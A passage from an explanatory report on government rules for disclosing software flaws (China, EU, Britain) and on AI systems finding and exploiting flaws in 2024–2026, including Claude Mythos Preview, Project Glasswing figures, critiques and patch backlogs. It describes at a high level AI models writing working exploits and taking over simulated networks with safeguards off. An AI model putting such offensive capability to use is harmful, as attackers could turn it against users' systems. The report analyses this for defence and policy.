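The rules require MIIT to share the reports with the Ministry of Public Security, which oversees the police, and with CNCERT/CC, the national computer emergency team. They don't require it to share them with the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's civilian intelligence service, but Cary and Del Rosso traced a route by which the MSS could get them. CNCERT/CC runs a flaw database and distributes the contents to partner organizations. One partner is the Beijing office of an MSS bureau that has spent two decades getting early access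 to flaws. Another is a military contractor with links to the hack of Anthem, an American health insurer.

That is good evidence that the MSS has access to the flaws, but not that it uses them. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) states as fact that the MSS exploits flaws submitted to the government. Some of the public evidence for that claim concerns flaws from other channels. In 2017 the security company Recorded Future found that a separate database, run by the MSS, had published serious flaws late, probably so that the ministry's hackers could use them first. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that leaked chats from i-Soon, a Chinese security firm, mention a request to the police ministry for zero-days from the Tianfu Cup, a hacking contest. Microsoft reported in 2022 that Chinese groups were using more zero-days and called the new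 rules a "likely" cause, but it had less than a year of data.

None of this evidence traces a particular flaw from a maker's report to a break-in. But it makes it very likely that the security services read these reports, and makers would be unwise to assume otherwise.

The MSS also has its own suppliers. In 2023 its database had 151 member companies. Cary and Del Rosso calculated from the membership rules that these companies must together employ at least 1,190 flaw researchers and hand over at least 1,955 flaws a year, 141 of them critical. That is nearly twenty times the roughly 100 flaws that the US government reviewed in the one year for which a number leaked. The comparison is loose because the Chinese figure is a required minimum, not a count of flaws delivered, and many of the flaws may be minor.

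Public disclosure inside China fell after 2021. CNCERT/CC's database had published a few hundred flaws a year in industrial control systems, the computers that run factories and power plants, but it published ten in 2022. Cary and Del Rosso reason that if MIIT had been passing reports to the makers, patches would have followed and the database would have published the flaws. Slow patching of industrial equipment could account for some of the drop. But at least one foreign company told them that it reported flaws in its own products to MIIT, received no reports from MIIT of flaws that others had found in them, and was getting far fewer reports from China than before.

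Flaws in Chinese products still reach the international record, often without the maker's help. Mosk counted 2,099 flaws in Chinese firms' products published between October 2025 and September 2026, and 94 percent had a CVE identifier. VulDB, an independent issuer acting for researchers, issued 44 percent of the firms' CVE entries. Anyone beyond the reach of Chinese law can publish this way. The 94 percent covers only published flaws, so it can't be used to estimate how many unpublished flaws MIIT knows about. Mosk found no amendment to the rules since 2021 and no sign that China tightened disclosure in 2026.

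### The European Union: 24 hours once an attack is known

The European Union adopted the Cyber Resilience Act in October 2024 to set security requirements for products that contain software. The act's reporting duty began as planned on September 11, 2026. Most of its other obligations start on December 11, 2027, according to Skadden's *Get Ready* (2026), a law firm's notice to clients. The online platform for the reports was not yet live on June 29, 2026, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *With Reporting Due on 11 September 2026, ENISA's Single Reporting Platform* (2026). On the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* pages, officials said they were testing the platform and still promised it for September 11.

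A maker that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product has three deadlines:

- Within 24 hours, it sends an early warning that lists the member states where it knows the product is available.
- Within 72 hours of learning of the attack, it describes in general terms the flaw, the exploit and what users can do.
- Within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available, it sends a final report on the flaw's severity and anything it knows about the attackers.

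Makers send their reports to the computer security incident response team (CSIRT) of the country where they have their main establishment and, at the same time, to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The national team then passes them to its counterparts wherever the product is available. The maker must also tell affected users, and if it delays, the national teams may tell them instead. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* (2026) explains that makers have to report attacks even on products they stopped supporting years ago, but don't have to search old products for flaws.

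The rules on delaying onward notice came late. In the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026), published in April and in force from May, a national team may hold a report back from other teams if sharing it would do more harm than good and limits on its handling would not solve the problem. One of these conditions must also apply:

- The maker expects to have a fix or user guidance within 72 hours.
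- The report contains enough for someone to build an exploit.
- The team can tell the others enough to protect themselves without sending everything.
- The team is the go-between in a coordinated disclosure, and the parties have not yet agreed to release the details.

A team may also bypass a counterpart that has been hacked or cannot keep secrets. It may stop sending reports through the platform if an attack has put the platform's confidentiality in doubt.

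ENISA still sees the report in all these cases. To limit ENISA to an outline, the maker must state in its 72-hour notice that attackers have used the flaw in only that one country, that sharing the details would harm the country's essential interests, or that sharing them would create an imminent high risk. The essential-interests clause is the closest the act comes to a rule on retention. But a government that wanted time to use a flaw would need the maker to invoke the clause, and the maker could still release a patch.

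### Why a store of open flaws attracts spies

Compulsory reporting gathers unfixed flaws in one place, and anyone who breaks in can take them all. Cary and Del Rosso made this argument against building an American version of China's database. They wrote that a shared store of flaws and intrusions would be a significant target for foreign intelligence services, partly because spies could learn from it which of their operations defenders had noticed. They also doubted that the US government could do much with the reports, since it has neither the authority nor the capacity to defend private networks, and the gap between report and patch averaged only nine days in 2018 and 2019.

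The European Commission concedes that the Union's cybersecurity "would be heavily impacted" if attackers got hold of a report detailed enough to build an exploit from. A report on a product sold throughout the EU could reach 27 national teams as well as ENISA, and the Commission gives outdated software as one reason not to trust a team with secrets. Another worry is that the act's reporting articles limit details of unpatched flaws to people who need to know, but do not expressly exclude intelligence agencies.

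The objection is even weaker against the EU's rule than against China's. In Mosk's data, attackers exploited only about 1 percent of published flaws within three months of publication, so the EU should collect far fewer reports than a country that demands every flaw. Someone is already using each flaw reported to the EU, which makes it less valuable to a thief. These flaws also tend to be patched quickly. Mosk cites research in which flaws stayed unpatched for a median of 9 days after someone detected an attack, although the mean was 34 days, so a minority must stay unpatched much longer. The counterintelligence part of the argument still applies in full, because anyone who reads an EU report of an exploited flaw learns that someone has noticed an attack.

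Collecting reports can also help defenders, because national teams can warn organizations and help them block attacks before a patch exists. Cary and Del Rosso concede that China's database could serve the same purpose if security companies can read all of it, but they could not confirm that the companies have full access.

### One flaw under three sets of rules

Suppose a company in California has its AI examine a file-transfer program that banks and hospitals use. The program's maker is based in Dublin and sells it in Britain, China and every EU country. The AI finds a flaw that lets a stranger run commands on the server. The company tells the maker the next day. Attackers find the same flaw. The maker notices them on day 20 and releases a patch on day 30.

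| Event | British Equities Process | China's 2021 rules | EU Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0: the AI finds the flaw | No duty to report | No deadline for a foreign finder | No duty to report |
| Day 1: the finder tells the maker | No duty to report | Maker must tell MIIT by day 3 | Finder or maker may report voluntarily |
| Day 20: the maker learns of the attacks | No duty to report | MIIT should already have the report | Maker must warn the Irish team and ENISA by day 21 and send details by day 23 |
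| Day 30: the maker releases a patch | No duty to report | Researchers may publish, without exploit code | Maker's final report is due by day 44 |

The Californian finder has no duty to tell any of the three governments. Britain's process binds only officials, and it applies only once GCHQ knows of the flaw. If the finder voluntarily tells an EU national team about the attacks, that team must tell the software's maker. Reporting places no new obligations on the finder.

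A finder in China would have less freedom. It could tell the Dublin maker but not a foreign security firm or coordinator, and it could publish before the patch only if the maker and MIIT agreed. If it also counted as a network operator, as a company with an online service might, it could face the two-day deadline itself.

In the EU, the reporting duty falls on the maker. From December 2027, importers and distributors will have to tell the maker about any flaw they learn of in its products. Stewards, the organizations that support open-source projects, will have to report exploited flaws to the extent that they help develop the software. ENISA already lists stewards as future users of its Single Reporting Platform (SRP).

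If the company in California tells the Dublin maker about the flaw, China's reporting deadline starts to run. If the maker complies, MIIT will know about the flaw for at least 27 days before the patch, and the police ministry could know for nearly as long. Irish and EU officials need not hear of it until day 21, and GCHQ may never hear of it. Some foreign makers may not comply, since Cary and Del Rosso found only a handful of foreign firms on the membership list for industrial systems. The California company could shorten the wait for a patch by sending a proposed one with its report. It could also hold the report until it had written a patch, but then the maker would learn of the flaw later and attackers might find it first.

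## 2024 to 2026: AI systems go from finding one flaw to finding thousands

In 2024, it was still news when an AI system found one serious flaw in widely used software. In early October, Big Sleep, a joint project of Google's Project Zero and its AI laboratory DeepMind, found one in SQLite, a database that many other programs include. The developers fixed it the same day, before the faulty code reached an official release. Google Project Zero (2024) believed this was the first public case of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory flaw in widely used software. An agent is a language model that uses tools and works through many steps on its own.

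The team had narrowed the task by giving the model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, recent changes to SQLite's code and asking it to look for related mistakes that might remain. The team then tried to find the same flaw by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of semi-random inputs and watching for crashes. Fuzzing did not find the flaw in 150 hours of processor time. Even so, the team thought a fuzzer built specially for SQLite would probably do at least as well as the model.

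DARPA, the US military's research agency, measured the ability more systematically in its AI Cyber Challenge. The organizers planted flaws in real open-source programs, so they knew which ones the competing systems missed. DARPA (2024) reported that at the August semifinal the systems together found 22 planted flaws and one real bug, in SQLite. That discovery gave Google's team the idea of looking for flaws in SQLite.

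According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the seven teams in the final a year later found 54 of 63 planted flaws, or 86 percent, up from 37 percent at the semifinal. They patched 43. They also found 18 real flaws, one of which the maintainers independently found and fixed at about the same time. The average task cost about $152. These results combine all seven teams, so they don't show how well any single system did.

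In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic said that its new public model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found more than 500 high-severity flaws in open-source software. According to SC Media's *Anthropic* (2026), the model had ordinary utilities and fuzzers but no custom tools. A month later, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported that the same model had found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it had fixed in 2025. The Firefox result is smaller but more convincing, because the software's maker rated the flaws.

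### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it did not plan to release to the public. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) described about a month of testing inside the company. The model had found flaws, many of them ten or twenty years old, in every major operating system and web browser. This ability came with general improvements in coding and reasoning, without special training.

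The researchers put a program and its source code on a machine with no internet connection. The model rates each of the program's files from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting flaw. A file of constants gets a 1, and one that reads data from untrusted sources gets a 5. Many copies of the model then each examine a different file, so that they don't all find the same flaw. Each copy reads the code, looks for possible flaws, runs the program to test them, and either writes a report or concludes that there is nothing to find. Another copy reads the report and checks whether the flaw is real and important enough to pursue. Human specialists then check the most serious flaws before Anthropic tells the program's maintainer.

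Most of the early finds were memory errors, like the one in the invented image library. Researchers like them partly because a standard tool detects when a program touches memory it shouldn't, so they can rule out a model's wrong guesses. Anthropic had sent Mozilla 112 such bugs from Opus 4.6, and all of them were real. The tool doesn't detect a faulty login check, so a person has to work out whether the program is misbehaving.

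A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. The most serious was a 27-year-old flaw that let a stranger crash a machine over the network. The run that found it cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a video library, cost about $10,000. One flaw they found was 16 years old, and automated tests had executed the faulty line five million times without catching it. Carlini and colleagues concede that this flaw would be hard to exploit.

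Anthropic worried about its models' ability to exploit flaws as well as find them. In a test on Firefox flaws that Mozilla had already patched, Opus 4.6 wrote a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times. The test left out the browser's sandbox and other defenses, so these exploits would not have taken over a real user's computer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calls Mythos Preview a major advance in exploit development. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning.

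### Who got access

Anthropic gave a group of organizations access to the model for defensive work in a program called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists twelve launch partners: Anthropic itself; Google, Microsoft, Apple and Amazon Web Services; the chipmakers NVIDIA and Broadcom; the network equipment maker Cisco; the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It had also discussed the model's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials.

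Anthropic chose the members of Project Glasswing. Mosk notes that Anthropic's terms already barred companies controlled from China or Russia, and that independent researchers who live on bug bounties got nothing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on June 2, reports that the company added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers. In October the company moved the members into a wider program with three levels of access, for which security professionals can apply.

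Anthropic, a private company, decided who would get early access to the strongest tool for finding flaws. It said defenders needed a head start before similar models spread, and it suggested that an independent body might eventually take over the work.

### What each Glasswing number counts

The best-known figure comes from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a May 22 update with the same short title as the launch announcement. It reports that about 50 partners found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity in their own software in the first month. Cloudflare, which runs a large network for websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox. There is no public breakdown for most partners, and Anthropic did not say what share of all the flaws had been confirmed.

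Anthropic ran a separate search of more than 1,000 open-source projects and published much more about it. The table shows its May figures, which cover only the flaws that the model itself rated serious, alongside the November totals from the company's public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026), which cover flaws of every severity.

| Stage | May 22: rated serious by the model | November 2: all severities |
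|---|---|---|
| Candidates found | 6,202 | 37,966 |
| Candidates checked | 1,752 | 6,376 |
| Judged valid | 1,587 (90.6% of those checked) | 6,009 (94.2% of those checked) |
| Judged serious | 1,094 (62.4% of those checked) | Not among the headline totals |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 | 5,087 |

A candidate is any distinct crash or suspected flaw that the model produced, counted before anyone looked at it. In May there were 23,019 candidates of all severities. Six outside security firms do nearly all the checking, which involves reproducing the problem, deciding whether it is real and rating its severity. Anthropic sends some reports to maintainers without an outside check, so the 530 serious reports in May aren't a subset of the 1,094 that checkers had confirmed as serious.

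Anthropic multiplied the 6,202 candidates by the 62.4 percent and estimated that it had already found nearly 3,900 serious flaws in open-source code. That assumes the unchecked candidates are as likely to be serious flaws as the checked ones. An earlier projection had been too optimistic. In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that reviewers agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 percent of 198 cases, and projected thousands more serious flaws from that rate. By May, reviewers had confirmed as serious only 69 percent (1,094 of 1,587) of the valid flaws that the model had rated serious.

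The 94.2 percent of flaws counted as valid includes those that somebody had already reported and those that the maintainer is unlikely to fix because the faulty code is hard to reach. The firms also start with the candidates that look most serious, so their results may not apply to the rest.

In its April post, Anthropic promised that contractors would manually validate every report before the company sent it. By May 22 it had sent 1,129 reports without that step, saying the maintainers had asked for them. These were about seven in ten of the 1,596 reports sent to 281 projects by that day, a total quoted by Coopersmith (2026) in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. In November the share was still 63 percent (3,225 of 5,087), and Anthropic warns on the dashboard that these unvalidated reports may include false alarms.

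Even with that shortcut, Anthropic had at least 28,000 candidates in November that it had not reported and no outside firm had checked. Many will be mistakes or duplicates, but the company says many confirmed flaws are also waiting because it lacks the capacity to report them. The US government disclosed 39 flaws through its equities process in fiscal year 2023. Anthropic reported 5,087 from twelve months of searching, and maintainers had patched 629 of them. It still had to decide which of its unreported findings to send next.

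### How a hash proves what a company knew

Anthropic can't publish the details of an unfixed flaw without helping attackers, so outsiders would normally have to take its word for what it found. It uses hashes to solve part of this problem. A hash function is a public formula that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. Changing one comma in the file gives a completely different string. Nobody has a practical way to recover the file from the string, or to make another file that produces the same string.

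Suppose the model had found the bad multiplication in the invented image library. Anthropic would write a file with the project's name, the place in the code, a description of the flaw and the steps to reproduce the crash. At first it would publish only the file's hash. After the disclosure window closed, it would publish the file, and anyone could hash it and compare the result with the earlier hash. A match would prove that the company had exactly that file when it published the hash. A stranger couldn't find the flaw earlier by hashing guesses, because the file contains too much detail to guess.

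Until then the hash proves very little. Carlini and colleagues point out that the files behind their hashes could be empty. The "date committed" in Anthropic's ledger comes from the company's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash went online, which is the only date outsiders can confirm. The hash also doesn't show when Anthropic told the maintainer, or whether a spy agency had known of the flaw for years.

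The ledger had 7,349 entries on November 2. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that a withdrawn entry keeps its hash and date, so the company can't publish thousands of guesses and quietly delete the wrong ones. No government discloses as much about the flaws it holds. But a hash can prove only that someone knew of a flaw, so it would not have helped the American officials who denied in 2014 that they had known about Heartbleed.

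### What the skeptics found

Daniel Stenberg leads development of curl, a program and library for transferring data over the internet. After Mythos Preview examined curl's code in the spring, he confirmed one low-severity flaw. In *Mythos Finds a Curl Vulnerability* (2026) he called the fuss over the model "an amazingly successful marketing stunt for sure".

Stenberg's second encounter with Anthropic's tools produced better data. In late October curl signed up for OSS Scanner, an Anthropic service for open-source projects, and on November 5 it received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg gives the maintainers' verdicts in *curl on OSS-Scanner*: five were vulnerabilities, all low-severity, 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one came with a suggested fix that would have introduced the very flaw being reported.

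That means 11 percent of the reports described vulnerabilities, but 41 of the 45, or 91 percent, described something really wrong with the code. The second figure is close to the one Anthropic reports from its own reviewers, whose count includes real mistakes that the maintainer doesn't regard as security problems. Stenberg concluded that the reports were of high quality but "way too eager" to call things vulnerabilities. The service had rated 44 of the 45 low severity and one medium, so it hadn't presented any of them as dangerous. Curl is also a hard test, because it had recently raised its bar for what counts as a vulnerability and people have searched its code for decades, so most software would probably yield more.

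The security company VulnCheck is harsher in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It traced 442 CVE entries to Anthropic, about 0.5 percent of all those published in 2026, and found that attackers had used only two of the flaws. The CVE count is a useful check on the larger numbers, but the exploitation count is weaker evidence because attackers use few published flaws of any kind, and the project was meant to get to flaws before they did.

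VulnCheck also cites the duplicates in the ledger, which rose from two in September to 1,670 in November, as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first. But Anthropic uses that label for a finding that matches another of its own, so the rise doesn't show how often outsiders found the same flaws. The company had discovered that it was counting many flaws twice, an embarrassing error, and three of its published totals fell when it corrected this.

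In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, published in June, Schneier (2026) welcomed the finds but had a more basic complaint. He thought there was "something fishy about the data" and objected to Anthropic withholding the details while asking for trust. Anthropic has since been addressing part of this complaint for open-source flaws by publishing more of the files behind the hashes in the ledger. The ledger doesn't cover the ten thousand flaws in the partners' own products.

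The best outside evidence on the partners comes from Mosk, who compared thirteen Glasswing firms with Chinese and Russian technology companies that could not get the model. Public records, which Anthropic doesn't control, show that the Glasswing firms more than doubled their published flaws, an increase of about 36 per firm per month, and published about two and a half times as many high-impact ones. Across the thirteen firms, that is roughly 470 extra flaws a month, far short of ten thousand. Anthropic's claim could still be right, because there were other partners, publication lags behind discovery, and companies often fix their own online services without publishing anything.

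### How far the ability had spread by late 2026

In the spring Mythos Preview had a clear lead. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, called it a step up over earlier models. It was the first to complete the institute's simulated attack on a corporate network, succeeding in three of ten attempts with nobody defending the network. On ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits, Mosk gives scores of 57.2 for Mythos Preview, 40.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 38.1 for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's best public model at the time. OpenAI, like Anthropic, offered less restricted versions of its models only to vetted security professionals.

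Anthropic acknowledged in May that, besides Mythos Preview, many public models could already find large numbers of flaws. By late November 2026, the curl project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year from all sources. Stenberg assumed that somebody else with a capable model would have found the same problems if Anthropic hadn't sent its 45 reports.

Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have comparable models within six to twelve months, and OpenAI had them in less than six. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reported on December 1 that both OpenAI models had taken over the institute's most difficult simulated network in every run they completed. The institute had not deliberately left a way in, and both models did original security research to find one. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost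 was $168. The conditions favored the attacker, because the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. But OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded on this network.

In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimated how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed models. Six to seven months before mid-October was March or April, about when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, although an average lag doesn't prove that any open-weight model matches Mythos Preview. People who run an open-weight model on their own computers don't have to apply to Anthropic or OpenAI for access, and no company's disclosure policy governs what they do with the flaws they find.

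## April to December 2026: whether fixes and disclosure deadlines kept pace

Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone writes a fix and users install it. In 2026 the large companies with early access to Claude Mythos Preview published more than twice as many flaws as before and took no longer to fix the flaws reported to them. Open-source maintainers had more trouble keeping up, and by November they had patched about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had sent them. That month Anthropic and Google's Project Zero both announced that they would soon give everyone less time to fix flaws before disclosure.

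### What the large companies did with the model

The evidence on the large companies comes from Mosk. He counted the flaws that thirteen Glasswing firms published each month from October 2025 to September 2026, and compared those counts with the counts for 267 Chinese firms that Anthropic's terms excluded. His method, difference-in-differences, measures how the count changed after the Glasswing firms got the model, then subtracts the change at the Chinese firms over the same months. Anything that affected both groups equally, such as better public tools, cancels out.

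Before the launch a Glasswing firm published about 29 flaws a month and the average Chinese firm fewer than one, so Mosk compared percentage growth. His equation is:

log(1 + N) = firm effect + month effect + β × access

N is the number of flaws a firm published in a month, and access is 1 once the firm had the model and 0 otherwise. He added 1 to N because many firms published nothing in some months, and zero has no logarithm. He estimated β at 0.784, which means the Glasswing firms published roughly e^0.784 ≈ 2.2 times as many flaws as they would have without access. When he tested a launch date a year earlier than the real one, the effect disappeared, as it should if the model caused it.

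Chinese firms are an imperfect comparison group because they are smaller, they work under the two-day reporting rule, and five of them, led by the router makers Tenda and TOTOLINK, account for about two-thirds of the group's flaws. Measured against 26 large firms outside China, the increase is only about 40 percent. That comparison stops in May because some of those firms may have received the model in June, so it leaves out the summer, when the effect grew. The size of the change is therefore much less certain than its direction.

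The extra flaws look like new discoveries rather than a backlog that companies had left unpublished. The median time between reserving a CVE number and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22. Before access, a firm's own staff found about 4 of its published flaws per month, compared with 32 afterward. Missing permission checks and other mistakes that no automatic test can confirm rose about as much as memory errors.

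To see whether the surge in AI-found flaws slowed down fixes, Mosk used 658 flaws that the Zero Day Initiative had reported to software makers, because it records when it sends each report and publishes a notice once a fix is out. The Glasswing firms got no slower, and his estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13 percent. But they were already slow before they had the model, fixing only 28 percent of these flaws within 90 days.

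That is surprising given Project Zero's record. According to Google Project Zero, since February 2015 makers had fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws (85 percent) within 90 days and another 238 during the grace period. The two programs report different flaws to different mixes of makers, but the Zero Day Initiative also allows 120 days, while Project Zero allowed 90. Makers probably work to whatever deadline the finder sets, which is the best argument for a shorter one.

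The groups that package Linux for users, such as Debian, Ubuntu, Red Hat and SUSE, also kept up. They had no access to the model, yet they shipped fixes for the Glasswing firms' published flaws in a median of one day, the same as before.

None of this shows that fixing kept pace with finding. A flaw enters Mosk's data only when someone publishes it, usually with a fix ready, so the data omit flaws still waiting in a company's queue. They also don't show whether anyone installed the patches. The thirteen firms' extra disclosures fall far short of the ten thousand serious flaws that Anthropic credits to its partners, and Mosk takes that gap as a sign that fixing may be the next constraint.

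### Whether attackers used the extra flaws

Attackers didn't have the model, but they could read every notice a company published, so more disclosure could have led to more attacks. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4 percent of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of publication. Afterward, that share fell by about two-thirds relative to the Chinese firms.

The evidence for the drop is mixed. Relative to the 26 large firms outside China, the one-month drop is not statistically significant, though a similar drop over three months is. Relative to the Chinese firms, only the one-month drop is significant. Mosk calls the decline "suggestive rather than established".

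More importantly, attackers exploited about as many flaws after the launch as before: about 6.5 of the flaws the firms published each month were exploited within three months of publication. At the earlier rate of 1.9 percent, that implies about 340 published flaws a month. If the total rises by two-thirds to about 570 and attackers still exploit 6.5, the share exploited falls to 1.1 percent.

So attackers were not using most of the extra flaws. This is mildly good news, since publishing them doesn't seem to have helped attackers much. It does not show that AI took flaws away from attackers, because the number of zero-days stayed at about four a month instead of falling. It may be too early to tell, because attackers had probably developed most of that summer's zero-days before April. The counts are also so small that Mosk can rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate change in either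 direction.

Google Threat Intelligence Group was less reassuring. Its *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published on September 30, found that AI was "measurably changing" how fast people find flaws, how fast attackers exploit them and which kinds turn up. Kovacs (2026), in *Google*, highlights the finding that flaws discovered by AI are more likely to allow remote code execution, which lets an attacker remotely run commands on someone else's computer.

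Part of that probably comes from where people point the models, since the memory errors that Anthropic's researchers looked for first often let an attacker run code. Google's conclusion about exploitation need not conflict with Mosk's flat count, which covers only thirteen firms' products. One warning sign in his results is that published exploit code for the firms' flaws rose by about two-thirds, in step with the disclosures, so the supply of attack tools grew even though observed attacks did not.

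### More reports for everybody else

Mosk also followed 7,237 researchers outside the Glasswing firms who had found flaws in 2024. After the launch, those who had specialized in the Glasswing firms' code reported 57 percent fewer flaws in it and about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese makers' code. The numbers per person are tiny (the most exposed researchers reported about one fewer flaw in Glasswing firms' code every two years), and part of the decline may have started before the launch.

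Mosk interprets this as a benefit spreading to software that the model had not reached. It is a benefit if someone working on that software has time to deal with the reports.

The record for open-source software is poor. Anthropic's November total of 5,087 reported flaws covered 680 projects, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). Of those flaws, 629 (12 percent) had confirmed patches.

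The rate slightly understates the maintainers' performance, since most of the reports were recent. Anthropic had sent only 1,596 by May 22. But even if all 629 patches belonged to that oldest batch, about 60 percent of the batch would have gone more than five months without a confirmed patch. Some of those reports were duplicates or mistakes, so the real share could be lower, but maintainers did not keep up under any reading of these figures.

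Anthropic's own ledger looks even worse. It listed 217 entries as fixed on the day the dashboard counted 629 patches, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). But the ledger is a bad guide to timing. Garrity (2026) noticed in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that Anthropic had not updated it between May 22 and early September, when it showed 202 fixes.

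### Why volunteers fall behind

The two sets of figures differ partly because they were counted differently. Mosk counts published flaws, most of which already had a fix. Anthropic counts every report from the day it is sent, so each unfixed flaw lowers the fix rate. Microsoft and Apple might also look worse if they published their internal queues this way.

But the work is also different for volunteers. An engineer at Cisco who runs the model on Cisco's code decides when to start the next search, and she has colleagues whose job is to write and test the patch. A volunteer gets the results of a search that somebody else started. Anthropic's reports average seven or eight per project, but they arrive in batches, like the 45 that curl got in one email, and others send reports too. Someone who knows the code then has to work out which ones matter.

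*Cyber experts warn AI is overwhelming their response to system flaws* (Miller, 2026) reports that Michael Duffy, the acting federal chief information security officer, said at a security conference in August that flaws awaiting a fix were stacked "higher than they've ever been stacked before". Jonathon Ellison of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre blamed years of underinvestment, which fits the open-source figures better than blaming slow maintainers does.

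To reduce its maintainers' work, curl changed its rules in October and now asks people to post reports of low- and medium-severity flaws on its public bug tracker, where maintainers handle them like any other bug. In *Dear Open Source Developers*, Bressers (2026) urges other projects to do the same because they are "drowning in vulnerability reports". Private handling takes time because maintainers have to limit who knows about the flaw, prepare the fix without revealing it and agree on a publication date. For a minor flaw, that effort may protect very little. The risk is that a flaw is rated too low and an attacker reading the tracker sees a use for it that the maintainers missed.

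### The strain on the databases

Each published flaw also makes work for the people who keep the records. The CVE list gained 176,384 entries between January 2024 and October 2026, about 5,200 a month. At that rate, a year's numbers under the original format would run out in two months.

A CVE entry is often of little use on its own. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by a US standards agency, adds a severity score, the type of mistake and a machine-readable list of the affected products. Scanning tools can use that list to check whether an organization runs the faulty software. When Mosk downloaded the database on September 10, only 71 percent of the Glasswing firms' flaws published since early June had a product list. By October 28, 93 percent did.

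The NVD was weeks behind but caught up on most of these entries. A defender who relied on it in September would have missed more than a quarter of the flaws, all of which were public and in some of the world's most widely used software. Mosk gives no comparable figure from before the launch, so it's unclear whether AI caused the lag.

The records also make it hard to count the flaws that AI finds. Fewer than half of the CVE entries name a finder. Mosk searched makers' notices, bounty programs and code changes for more names and still had none for about a quarter of the flaws. Any count also depends on finders choosing to say they used AI.

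### PHP and OpenAI's five stages

In October maintainers fixed two flaws in PHP, the open-source language behind a great many websites. The security firm Calif had found one of them with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and another firm, Wiz, independently found both. The response took two months, and OpenAI used the experience to propose a general procedure for critical flaws in widely used software, which Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, describes in five stages:

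1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw, write a fix and test it. They also have AI models look for ways around the fix and for similar mistakes nearby.
2. Organizations that need time to prepare get early notice. A hosting company might test a temporary defense, and a security company might write a filter that blocks the attack.
3. The responders bring in governments. For PHP these included the White House, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partners abroad.
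4. Once the plans for the fix and its publication are firm, the maintainers tell more distributors, service providers and operators.
5. After the patch is out, the responders publish guidance and help people install it.

OpenAI would choose whom to tell early based on what an organization protects, how long it needs and whether it can keep a secret, but the maintainers would make the final decision. Each participant would get only the information its job requires, which could range from signs of an attack to look for in its logs to a working exploit.

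The plan suits flaws like the ones in PHP, which affect a vast number of websites whose owners can't all patch on the same day. But every stage adds people who know about an unpatched flaw. Syed and Khan (2026) point out in *PHP2Shell and the Future of AI-Discovered Vulnerability Disclosure* that Amazon's cloud division saw attempts to exploit the PHP flaws before they were public, though it wasn't sure that any had worked on real systems. The attackers could have found the flaws themselves, heard about them from someone who had early notice, or spotted a revealing change to the code. Syed and Khan caution that the evidence doesn't show that the attackers used AI.

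Installing the patch was not always enough. A web server keeps running the copy of PHP it has already loaded into memory, so even after an administrator installed the fixed version, the old version could keep running until someone restarted the process.

Syed and Khan suggest using software to reduce some of the confusion that grows with the number of participants. It cancels a person's approval to share something whenever the evidence, the recipients or the text changes. In a test, it refused all 650 improper requests, but Syed and Khan had invented those requests, and nobody has used the software in a real response.

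OpenAI set no disclosure window, and asked maintainers and operators how long one should be and how to weigh early notice against the risk of a leak. It also asked whether an operator that has lost access to its own system should be allowed to break in through the flaw to patch it. OpenAI's plan involves governments at the third stage, while the flaw is still unpatched, so it relies on them wanting the flaw fixed.

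### Shorter windows from 2027

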